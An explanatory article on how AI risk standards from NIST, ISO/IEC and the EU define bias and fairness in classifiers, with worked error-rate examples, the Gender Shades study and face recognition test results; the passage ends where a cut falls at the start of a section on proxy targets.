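# How AI risk standards define fairness and harmful bias, and why the definitions vary across cultures and applications

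## What AI risk standards are and how a model sorts people

AI risk standards are documents that set out how an organisation should find, measure and reduce the harm its artificial intelligence systems may cause. Government agencies and standards bodies write them, usually with people from companies, universities and civil society groups. The standards cover many kinds of harm, from physical accidents to leaks of private data. One is treating some people worse than others without good reason, as when software that ranks job applicants repeatedly gives capable women low rankings. Standards use the terms "bias" and "fairness" to discuss this harm, but they define those terms differently or leave them undefined.

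How much a definition matters to a company depends partly on the document it appears in. Some of these documents are only advisory. Others contain requirements that an auditor can check, and a few give a legal advantage to those who follow them.

### Who writes the documents and how they bind

In the United States, the main text is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, wrote it under a 2020 act of Congress. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's web page on the framework. NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It groups risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out where the system will operate and whom it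 may affect), measure, and manage.

NIST wrote the framework for voluntary use in every sector and did not set an acceptable level of risk. Organisations take that level from existing law or industry rules, and set their own where neither provides one. Two banks can therefore both follow the framework carefully and still tolerate different amounts of bias in their lending software.

NIST is revising the framework. In a notice above the online copy of the *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The passage on fairness in the framework's third chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), includes the word "equity", so the revision may well affect it. The 2023 wording stands until NIST publishes a new version.

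The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish most international standards on AI, under the label ISO/IEC. Their members are national standards organisations, which send experts to the drafting committees and vote on the drafts.

The letters after the label show whether a document can contain requirements. A technical report (TR) describes a subject, such as where bias comes from and how people measure it. It contains no requirements, so a company can neither comply with it nor breach it. A technical specification (TS) can contain provisional requirements. ISO and IEC publish one when a subject is still developing or when their members cannot yet agree on a full standard, then review it after a few years and confirm, revise or withdraw it. A full international standard has no extra letters and needs the widest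 agreement. In specifications and full standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company that ignores a "should" can still claim to comply.

NIST's framework borrows from all three kinds of document. It takes its definition of accuracy from a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, quotes a technical report on professional responsibility, and adapts its description of an AI system in part from a full standard, ISO/IEC 22989:2022. The same wording can therefore appear in documents with quite different authority.

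None of these documents binds anyone by itself. A customer can write any of them into a contract, and a legislature can refer to any of them in a statute. The obligation then comes from the contract or the statute.

In the European Union, the European Commission formally asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard in support of a particular law. The result is called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume the company's product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A standard on record-keeping, for example, would not help a company whose training data were in dispute. Following the standard is optional, but a company that chooses another way to meet the law has to demonstrate that its approach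 is good enough.

For AI, the relevant law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Many of its duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, including a duty to check the data for certain biases. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring among the high-risk uses.

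The standards for these systems are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard came out that month. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider of AI systems organises its work. The others were still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard for their duties on biased data. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission has not requested standards. It points companies to a Code of Practice instead, which brings no presumption of conformity.

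The delay has changed the law's own timetable. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which dates from 8 July 2026 and also bears the name Digital Omnibus on AI, the legislators cite the late standards, along with the late appointment of national authorities, as a reason why compliance had become harder than they expected. Under the amended *Article 113* of the AI Act, the high-risk duties now start on two dates:

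- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education and credit;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I), such as medical devices and toys.

The European Parliament's official timeline lists the same dates. The duties for stand-alone uses would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, so the change delays them by sixteen months. Until December 2027, an employer in the EU that uses software to sort CVs must comply with discrimination and data protection law, but not yet with the Act's high-risk rules.

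### How a classifier reaches a decision

CV-sorting software is a typical classifier, a program that puts each case into one of a few classes, here "invite" and "reject". Much of what the standards bodies have written about bias concerns classifiers.

To build a hiring model, a developer starts with records of past applicants. Each record contains features, which are the information the model will use to make its prediction, such as years of experience, qualifications and a test result. It also contains a label, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. The label might be whether a supervisor later rated the person as good at the job. Together, these records are the training data.

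Training a simple model means finding a weight for each feature. The training algorithm starts with arbitrary weights, compares the model's predictions with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. No one has to specify which features should matter. A feature gains weight if it helps predict the labels in the training records, whatever the reason for the connection.

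When a new person applies, the model uses its weights to combine that person's features into a score, often a number between 0 and 1. A high score means that the applicant resembles past applicants with good labels. To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to choose a cutoff, say 0.6, because training does not by itself determine one. The software then invites everyone at or above the cutoff. An employer with few interview slots may set a high cutoff, while a hospital that screens for a dangerous disease may set a low one because a missed case does more damage than a needless second test.

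A recruiter can also skip all this and ask a general-purpose chatbot to rate a CV. The rating then isn't based on records of the employer's past applicants, but once it produces a yes or no, mistakes can be counted the same way.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that 100 people apply for a job and 50 of them are qualified. The model selects 40 of the qualified applicants and 10 of the others. Every applicant then falls into one of four cells, and the table of those cells has the name "confusion matrix":

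| | Model selects | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Not qualified | 10 (false positives) | 40 (true negatives) | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

"Positive" here means only that the model marks the person as having the outcome it is meant to identify. A positive result helps a job applicant, but in benefit fraud detection it counts against the person, and a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion.

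Five rates come out of these numbers, and the rest of the subject depends on keeping them apart.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that truly has the outcome (here, is qualified) | 50 of 100 = 50% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that receives the favourable decision | 50 of 100 = 50% |
| True positive rate | Share of the qualified whom the model selects | 40 of 50 = 80% |
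| False positive rate | Share of the unqualified whom the model selects | 10 of 50 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of the selected who truly are qualified | 40 of 50 = 80% |

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse, especially here, where both are 80%. They have the same numerator, the 40 qualified people whom the model selects. The true positive rate divides that number by the number of qualified people, and the positive predictive value divides it by the number of people the model selects. A qualified applicant who wants to know her chance of being selected needs the true positive rate, while an employer who has to interview the people on the shortlist cares more about the positive predictive value.

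The two figures coincide only because the model happens to select exactly as many people as are qualified. If the employer lowers the cutoff, they come apart. Say the model now selects 45 of the qualified applicants and 20 of the others. The true positive rate rises to 90%, so fewer good candidates lose out. The false positive rate doubles to 40%, the selection rate goes up to 65%, and the positive predictive value falls to 45 out of 65, or about 69%. The base rate stays at 50%, since it is a fact about the applicants and no cutoff can alter it. One equation ties four of the five rates together:

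positive predictive value = true positive rate × base rate ÷ selection rate

With the lower cutoff this gives 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.65, which is again about 69%.

The employer can rarely fill in the whole table, because it learns how the people it hired turned out but seldom learns anything about the people it rejected. The 10 qualified applicants the model missed may therefore never appear in any record. Even for the people it hired, "qualified" only means that they were labeled as qualified.

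NIST gives false positive and false negative rates as examples of accuracy measures (the false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate) and adds that developers may break results down for different segments of the data. An employer worried about bias would do this, for example by making one table for women and another for men. It would then have five pairs of numbers, and some pairs might match while others did not. The employer cannot calculate which pair ought to match or how large a gap is too large. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment.

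NIST also does not offer a definition of fairness that would make the choice for the employer. It explains that a standard of fairness is hard to define because "perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and may shift depending on ...". An organisation that adopts the framework therefore has to manage harmful bias without a fixed account of what a fair result would be.

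## Bias, unwanted bias and harmful bias

An organisation must know what counts as bias before it can manage harmful bias, but standards bodies use the word in more than one sense. In statistics, bias is an error that consistently goes in one direction. ISO and IEC use the word for any systematic difference in treatment, good or bad. In everyday speech, it is an accusation of unfairness. Two engineers can therefore agree that a system is biased but disagree about whether it needs fixing.

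### An offset from the true value

The statistical sense is the narrowest. ISO/IEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) describes statistical bias as a "consistent numerical offset in an estimate relative to the true underlying value". A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased in this sense, but one whose readings scatter evenly around the true weight is not, however wide the scatter, because the errors cancel out over many weighings.

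Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between systematic and random error in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. NIST published the text as SP 1270, and the agency's framework refers readers to it for more about bias. Schwartz and colleagues explain that an AI system is biased in the statistical sense when it is systematically inaccurate. They also describe a legal meaning (discrimination that courts do not permit) and a cognitive and societal one (the assumptions that people and institutions bring to a system), and they argue that the statistical meaning alone misses much of the risk.

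Defining bias as an offset from a true value leaves a gap in hiring, because the employer has only labels, such as supervisors' past ratings, to compare a model against. If those supervisors rated women lower than they deserved, a model that reproduced the ratings perfectly would show no offset when tested against them.

### A difference in treatment

TR 24027 defines bias in general much more broadly, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". Treatment means any kind of action, including perceiving, representing or deciding about something. A camera that captures some faces less clearly than others therefore treats people differently, even before any software makes a decision. The definition also covers cases that don't involve people, such as ISO and IEC's example of astrophysicists classifying galaxies, where bias harms nobody.

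ISO/IEC point out that a classifier cannot work without bias in this sense. If it treated all subgroups equally, it would have to give every case the same answer. The hiring model in the earlier example selected 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the others. That gap is a systematic difference in treatment, and the model exists to produce it. An employer who rejected every applicant would show no bias by this definition, but the qualified applicants would not consider that fair.

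ISO and IEC use "bias" to describe what goes into a system and how it works, and reserve "fair" and "unfair" for its effects on people. They do not define fairness. Because "bias" is a neutral term here, an auditor can record a difference between groups without first proving that anyone did wrong, but an employer cannot tell from a finding of bias alone whether to act.

The definition has spread along with the report. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2025) published an identical text for comment as a draft Indian standard, and the Singapore Standards eShop (2026) lists a Singaporean edition as current. Not every ISO/IEC project uses bias in the neutral sense. In early 2026, members were voting on whether to start TS 26312, a specification on bias for healthcare organisations that treats bias as a fault. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation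 Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026), the project concerns models whose lower accuracy or uneven effects "may unfairly disadvantage certain demographic groups".

### When a difference becomes unwanted or harmful

ISO and IEC call a bias "desired" if the system needs it to meet its objectives, and "unwanted" if the objectives do not include it. NIST calls a bias "harmful" if it damages individuals, groups, organisations or society. NIST agrees that bias is not always bad. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of online shops whose software models customers' own leanings to give them a better experience.

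In many cases the two adjectives fit equally well. Three examples in TR 24027 help to show where they don't.

One of ISO and IEC's examples of a positive effect of bias is a hiring system for an occupation in which one gender has long been scarce. The training data reflect that history, so the developers compensate by building in a preference for one gender at the decision stage. A few lines later, ISO and IEC list hiring systems that favour candidates of one gender over another as a negative effect. The two systems might be impossible to tell apart from their outputs alone, so the classification depends on why the preference is there.

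It is also not a legal judgment. According to Schwartz and colleagues' summary of US law, courts find discrimination when a decision treats someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic, an attribute, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for different treatment. A man whose score fell below the cutoff because of the correction might well claim discrimination. ISO and IEC also note that reducing societal bias may increase statistical bias. Here, the adjusted scores may match the recorded outcomes less closely than before.

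Another example is a self-driving car whose software systematically mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants. This is a statistical bias, and presumably an unintended one, but ISO and IEC consider it neutral as long as the software gives equal priority to avoiding both. The same error could lead to deaths if it occurred in a van that maps hydrants for the fire service.

The remaining example is a voice assistant that fails to recognise people with speech impairments. ISO and IEC class this effect as negative because it can limit people's opportunities, even if nobody intended it and even though the assistant does not decide who gets a job or a loan.

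None of these biases is both wanted and harmful, so the table adds an invented case in which a landlord orders tenant-screening software that turns away families with children.

| Case | Systematic error? | Difference in treatment? | Unwanted (outside the objectives)? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring preference that offsets past exclusion | Possibly, compared with past records | Yes | No | No, in ISO/IEC's view |
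| Mailboxes mistaken for hydrants | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the car avoids both |
| Voice assistant that fails people with speech impairments | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the maker accepted it | Yes |
| Screening software that turns away families | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Because the landlord's software does exactly what its specification requires, its bias is not "unwanted" under a literal reading of ISO/IEC's wording, but it is clearly "harmful" in NIST's sense.

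### NIST's three categories

Bias can cause harm even when a landlord has no bad motives. NIST sorts biases into three categories by source, and all three can arise among people who mean well.

Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures and practices that favour some social groups over others. Schwartz and colleagues name institutional racism and sexism as the most common examples, but add that the cause may just be a majority following existing rules or norms. They also include everyday infrastructure designed without allowing for disabled people. An example would be an online job application form that does not work with a screen reader. Blind applicants who cannot complete the form never enter the employer's records, so a model trained on those records learns nothing about them.

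Computational and statistical bias occurs in datasets and algorithms. It often comes from a sample that does not represent the population, but Schwartz and colleagues list other causes. The data may be wrong, or too complex for the simple mathematical form the developers chose. The model may fit its training records too closely or too loosely. Developers can also introduce bias when they clean data, fill in missing values or handle outliers.

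Human-cognitive bias concerns how people use information, such as an AI system's output, to make decisions or fill in what they do not know. People rely on mental shortcuts, many of them useful. A recruiter who sees a low AI score before opening a CV may judge everything in it a little too harshly, an effect called anchoring. Designers' mental shortcuts also influence which data they collect and whether they think a task needs AI at all. Schwartz and colleagues warn that these biases are largely unconscious, so telling people about them does not bring them under control.

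In its 2023 framework, NIST writes that systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive bias "can occur in the absence of prejudice, partiality, or discriminatory intent". The phrase comes from Schwartz and colleagues, who applied it to statistical and computational bias and made a similar point about institutions. An employer therefore cannot show that its software is unbiased by proving that nobody on the staff dislikes women, and a finding of harmful bias is not in itself an accusation against the developers. The definition still includes deliberate bias, since NIST writes only that bias "can" occur without intent.

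A single system can have several of these problems at once. Schwartz and colleagues describe software that guesses a person's gender from distances measured on the face. It frequently mistakes young boys for girls, and it mistakes women for men more often as they get older. Too few training pictures of a group would make the software less accurate for that group, but it is also less accurate for age and ethnic groups in which male and female faces differ less. More pictures of older women might therefore remove only part of the error. The developers may also have overlooked people who are neither men nor women.

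ISO and IEC divide the sources of bias differently, into human cognitive bias, data bias and bias from engineering decisions. They place societal bias in the human cognitive group, whereas NIST gives institutions their own category. NIST's scheme seems more useful to an organisation looking for a remedy, because improving data and staff training can leave a harmful rule unchanged. Schwartz and colleagues argue that existing remedies concentrate on computational causes and overlook human and institutional ones.

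### Five kinds of unfair impact

The origin of a bias does not tell an organisation what damage to look for. For that, TR 24027 has a separate list of five common effects that people can perceive as unfair:

- Unfair allocation: a system unfairly gives or withholds opportunities or resources. CV software that favours years of continuous service, for example, puts people who took time off to care for relatives at a disadvantage.
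- Unfair quality of service: a system works less well for some people than for others, even if nobody loses an opportunity. Besides the voice assistant, there is the example that Mittelstadt (2024), in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, gives of software that classifies skin cancer less accurately on darker skin.
- Stereotyping: a system reinforces an existing stereotype, as when an image generator draws every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man.
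- Denigration: a system behaves in a demeaning way. A photo app might tag a person's portrait with the name of an animal.
- Over- or under-representation and erasure: a system shows too much or too little of a group, or leaves it out. A picture search for "doctor" could return 95 men in its first 100 results in a country where half of all doctors are women.

These kinds overlap, since the picture search also reinforces a stereotype, but they call for different tests. An employer can check for unfair allocation by comparing selection rates and error rates between groups, and similar comparisons work for quality of service. Denigration hardly affects such figures, because a photo app that produces an insulting result for one user in a million is still extremely accurate.

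Applying the list also requires judgement. ISO and IEC define unfair allocation as a system "unfairly" extending or withholding something, so someone must still decide what counts as unfair.

### Who decides that a bias is unwanted

The EU's AI Act does not define "bias", as Mittelstadt points out in a guide for equality bodies, the public institutions that combat discrimination in each country. Article 10(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights, or lead to "discrimination prohibited under Union ...". It describes these biases by their likely effects and does not mention the provider's intent. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify.

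CEN and CENELEC are drafting a European standard on bias, prEN 18283, to support Article 10 of the EU AI Act. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) reproduces its scope, which includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The provider develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. The scope mentions bias in the data and bias from the design of the algorithm, but not the institutional practices that NIST also counts as a source of bias.

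The word "includes" leaves room for biases that somebody wanted. ETUC's newsletter, however, describes the draft more narrowly, as one that "addresses bias that is not intended" by the provider or deployer. On that reading, the standard would not cover the landlord's software. The wording also affects a companion standard on data quality. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for both standards, outlines a June 2025 version of the companion standard that refers readers to the bias standard for removing bias from data.

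Neither wording is final. The drafters circulated a working draft in March 2026 for five weeks of consultation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the draft opened for public comment in October. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the English text as a German draft standard dated November 2026.

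At this stage, which CEN and CENELEC call the enquiry, their national members vote on the draft. A second, formal vote normally follows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary exception for AI standards. If the enquiry is positive, the two bodies can skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

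That exception does not help a draft that fails. The quality-management standard did not win enough support in its enquiry, which closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, about a year after the enquiry began. At the same pace, providers would get the bias standard in autumn 2027, shortly before the first high-risk duties begin.

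The main objection to the word "unwanted" is that it lets makers judge their own systems. Mittelstadt explains that a bias is unwanted if the provider or deployer of that particular system does not want it, so no general standard can list unwanted biases. Mittelstadt expects the standards to describe how to measure a gap between groups, but not to settle whether the gap is discriminatory. Under the Act, providers will also mostly assess their own systems. The same company can then write the specification, decide which departures from it count as unwanted, and check the result. Mittelstadt warns that this process may be biased too, for instance by ignoring people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as older women from an ethnic minority.

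Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, trace the problem to legislators, who left difficult moral questions about bias to bodies with mainly technical expertise. A standards committee can answer these questions itself, though it arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so, or it can seek agreement among parties with conflicting interests, which may be impossible. The committee avoids this choice by using the word "unwanted", which leaves the questions to companies.

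Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work because drafts are confidential while the committees are writing them. In late November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Defenders of the draft can reply that companies do not have a free choice. The draft's scope refers to unwanted bias "in the context of the AI Act", and a standard cannot override the Act's test in Article 10(2). The Commission's request, which Davis and Schmidt quote, also calls for standards that minimise risks to fundamental rights. In a January 2025 draft decision, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on those rights and limited borrowing from ISO documents that might conflict with the Act. ISO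 and IEC standards do not have to address fundamental rights, so a definition that suits their purposes may be too weak for the EU's.

Other duties narrow the choice further. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to fundamental rights. Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which they consider whom a system might harm and how badly. In a joint guide summarised by ETUC, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights recommend that the organisation involve affected people and be open with the public about the process. Under Article 77 of the Act, equality bodies that their governments have named for this purpose can request a provider's documentation. If the documentation is not enough, they can ask the national market surveillance authority to arrange tests.

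The reply is convincing in law but weaker in practice. Providers run their own risk management and deployers write their own impact assessments, so both processes still rely on organisations assessing themselves. Equality bodies are independent, but they need a reason to investigate. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found discrimination in how Facebook's software selects who sees job adverts, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Napolitano writes that both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found a striking gender gap in who saw the adverts.

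## Sampling: when some groups are thinly represented in the data

A model can work badly for a group just because the group is small, even if nobody intended this or made a mistake in collecting the data. Training adjusts the model to reduce total errors, and a large group usually contributes far more to that total than a small one.

### One cutoff for two groups

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, 950 from group A and 50 from group B. All took a test, and in both groups the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The applicants who can do the job are those who scored at least 50 in group A and at least 40 in group B, perhaps because group B took the test in a second language. The employer wants a single cutoff that produces as few errors as possible.

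| Single cutoff | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 (0%) | 5 (10%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| 45 | 47.5 (5%) | 2.5 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| 40 | 95 (10%) | 0 (0%) | 95 (9.5%) |

The best cutoff by this measure is 50. It causes no errors in group A, but the employer rejects all the qualified applicants in group B who scored between 40 and 50. Each one-point reduction in the cutoff would add, on average, half a qualified person from group B and 9.5 unqualified people from group A, so total errors would rise. An employer who looks only at the total sees a model that is right 99.5% of the time, but the true positive rate is 100% in group A and 83% in group B, where the model misses 5 of the 30 qualified applicants.

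Balancing the sample, with 500 people from each group, does not eliminate the errors, because the employer is still fitting one rule to two different relationships between score and ability. Lowering the cutoff by one point now corrects five decisions in group B and introduces five errors in group A, so every cutoff from 40 to 50 produces 50 errors in total. The employer can only choose how those errors are divided between the groups.

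The model can avoid these errors only with a second cutoff or a feature that accounts for the difference, such as the language in which each person took the test. A separate cutoff for a protected group may break discrimination law, and placing it accurately requires enough data. With 50 people in group B, the scores are about two points apart, which is close enough to place the cutoff fairly precisely, but with five people they would be 20 points apart.

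### Representative of whom?

If group B makes up 5% of all applicants, the original sample of 950 and 50 matched the applicants perfectly, and the model still failed group B. Other datasets do not match the people they are supposed to describe. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), a technical specification with the number TS 12791, defines two ways in which this happens and a term for the quality that is missing:

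- Selection bias can occur when the method of collecting samples gives a distorted picture of how cases are distributed in reality. An employer that keeps only online applications, and throws away those on paper, risks this.
- Coverage bias occurs when the population in a dataset "does not match the population" about which the model makes predictions. A model trained on flawless records of German applicants has this problem if the employer uses it in Kenya.
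- Representativeness is a "qualitative assessment" of how closely a dataset's properties approximate the statistical properties of the target population. Measures of the data's size, distribution or composition can put numbers on it.

The last definition depends on who belongs to the target population. ISO/IEC define this population as "AI subjects", the people or organisations that a system affects and about whom it will process data. They define users separately, as those who interact with a system or benefit from it. For CV-sorting software, the users are recruiters and the subjects are applicants. Neither group resembles the general population, which includes children and pensioners, so training data matched to the national census would represent the wrong population.

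The difference matters even more in policing. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an investigation of 100 US police departments, which found that officers were more likely to stop African Americans than people of other ethnicities, and more likely to run face recognition searches on them. A test set that matched the US population would therefore contain too few Black faces for this use.

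Under TS 12791, test data "shall be representative". Training data must be too, unless the algorithm is specifically designed to handle unrepresentative data. ISO/IEC also require organisations to document the conditions in which they will evaluate a system for bias. For example, the maker of a speech recognition system can record that it expects both native and non-native speakers. Deleting incomplete records can make carefully collected data less representative, because it may remove more records from one group than another.

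None of this guarantees enough data about a small group. A representative test set of 1,000 applicants would again contain only 50 people from group B. ISO/IEC partly address this by telling organisations to evaluate how well a dataset covers relevant subgroups, where appropriate. If a system's correctness differs between groups, the organisation must also inform the relevant stakeholders and explain why.

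### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru showed that average accuracy can obscure large differences between groups. In April and May 2017, they tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified people in photos as male or female.

"Gender Shades" first checked two existing collections of test photos and found that 79.6% of the people in the first and 86.2% in the second had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first, a US government collection released by NIST. The researchers therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. Each of the four combinations of skin type and sex made up between 21% and 30% of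 the new collection.

| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The overall error rates in the bottom row depend heavily on the mix of faces. If IBM's program had kept the same error rate within each group on the government collection, where 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

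Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately to check whether poor photos from some parliaments explained the gap. South Africa's portraits were consistent in pose and lighting, and its members had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the other members there.

The study is weaker evidence about the cause, because the companies did not disclose their training data and the researchers could not confirm that it contained too few darker-skinned women. They also suggested that skin colour itself might matter less than face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training photos. Within seven months, all three companies released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women, so the figures in the table describe their 2017 software, not their current products.

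### Face recognition since then

Face recognition software, unlike software that guesses a person's gender, decides whether two photos show the same person. It gives each pair a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. In 2019 NIST reported that the accuracy of most face recognition algorithms differed between demographic groups, and its continuing tests still show such differences.

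In the June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) presented NIST's results for an algorithm from 2023. It wrongly matched photos of two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons. At the same threshold, it wrongly matched photos of two different Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 comparisons, more than 200 times as often.

Searching a database multiplies such errors, because the software compares one photo with many others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes searches of a database of about 350,000 people. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that about 2 in 1,000 searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database produced a false positive. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40% of searches. With another, no group's rate was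 more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a buyer can avoid most of the difference by choosing an algorithm carefully.

Part of the larger gap arises because the database contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances of resembling someone in it. The gap is still about 60-fold after dividing each rate by the size of the group, as NIST does to estimate the underlying error rate. A group can be disadvantaged both by being scarce in the training data and by being common in the database.

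NIST attributes differences in false positives to two causes: developers do not train their algorithms on diverse data, and they do not train them to equalise false positive rates. Results from Chinese algorithms fit the first explanation. Grother notes that some of them produce few false matches on Chinese faces, and in 2022 NIST found that some had higher false match rates on European faces. If East Asian faces were harder to tell apart, the pattern should not reverse with the developer's country. This evidence is indirect, because it does not show what was in the training data.

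The threshold creates the same conflict as the employer's cutoff. NIST says a system normally uses a single threshold because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the photo. The agency recommends setting it for the group with the highest false positive rate, although minimising total error would usually do the opposite. This makes the software miss more true matches in every group.

These errors have had serious consequences. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, face recognition had been linked to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used the technology to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl they searched. Federal regulators noted higher false positive rates in shops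 that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

### Why small subgroups are hard to test

Buolamwini and Gebru found the largest errors by combining sex and skin type. Groups defined by two or more characteristics are called intersectional, and they get smaller with each characteristic an auditor adds. Of the 50 people in the employer's group B, perhaps 25 are women and 5 of those are over 55. If 3 of the 5 are qualified, the true positive rate for older women in group B can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

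Even 30 people are not many. The usual formula for the margin of error of a measured rate, at 95% confidence, is

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of people)

Suppose a subgroup contains 30 qualified applicants and the model selects 24 of them, a true positive rate of 80%. The margin of error is then about 14 percentage points, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. The formula is only approximate for so few people. At a measured rate of 50%, where the margin is widest, it is about 18 points. Comparing two subgroups of this size is harder because both rates are uncertain. If both are near 80%, a difference of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin for each rate to 5 points would take about 250 qualified people in each subgroup.

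A perfect score on a small group can also be due to chance. None of the three programs in *Gender Shades* misclassified any of the lighter-skinned women in the South African parliament, but there were only about 27 of them. A program that was wrong about 10% of such women would have a 6% chance of getting all 27 right.

Auditors can pool small groups to get larger samples, but pooling may average away the difference they are looking for. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and combines countries into regions, partly to enlarge its samples. Its South Asian group runs from Afghanistan to Myanmar. The agency decided against combining all of Asia because that would group together people who look very different. Testing many small groups separately can produce false alarms. An auditor who checks 60 groups at 95% confidence should expect about three, even if the model treats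 all the groups equally.

### What more data can repair

Collecting more data about a small group helps most when the model has too few examples to learn from, or the auditor has too few to measure how well the model works for that group. In either case, it can make sense to give the group a larger share of the sample than it has of the population. *Gender Shades* did this, and its collection of portraits was useful because it did not resemble any country's population. However, the overall error rate from such a sample is misleading unless the auditor weights each group by its real share of the population.

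Other causes lie outside the dataset. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that software fails to match two photos of the same person more often when poor lighting leaves dark skin underexposed, or when nobody adjusts the camera for someone very tall or very short. Better lighting or a movable camera may fix this. Schwartz and colleagues consider work on datasets vital but warn that no practice or combination of practices is a cure-all.

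More records also cannot undo past decisions that kept some people out. If supervisors underrate women, collecting more of their ratings only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

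## Measurement: when the recorded quantity stands in for the one that matters

Any label can have the same problem as supervisors' ratings. If the recorded quantity differs from the one the organisation cares about, even an accurate model trained on a perfect sample will reproduce the difference. An error of the same size for everybody leaves a ranking unchanged, but an error whose size depends on the group creates a bias between groups.

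Organisations often use a stand-in, or proxy target, because they cannot observe the quantity that matters. For example, a hospital might use the cost of each patient's treatment because it has no record of how much care each patient needs.

### Spending in place of need

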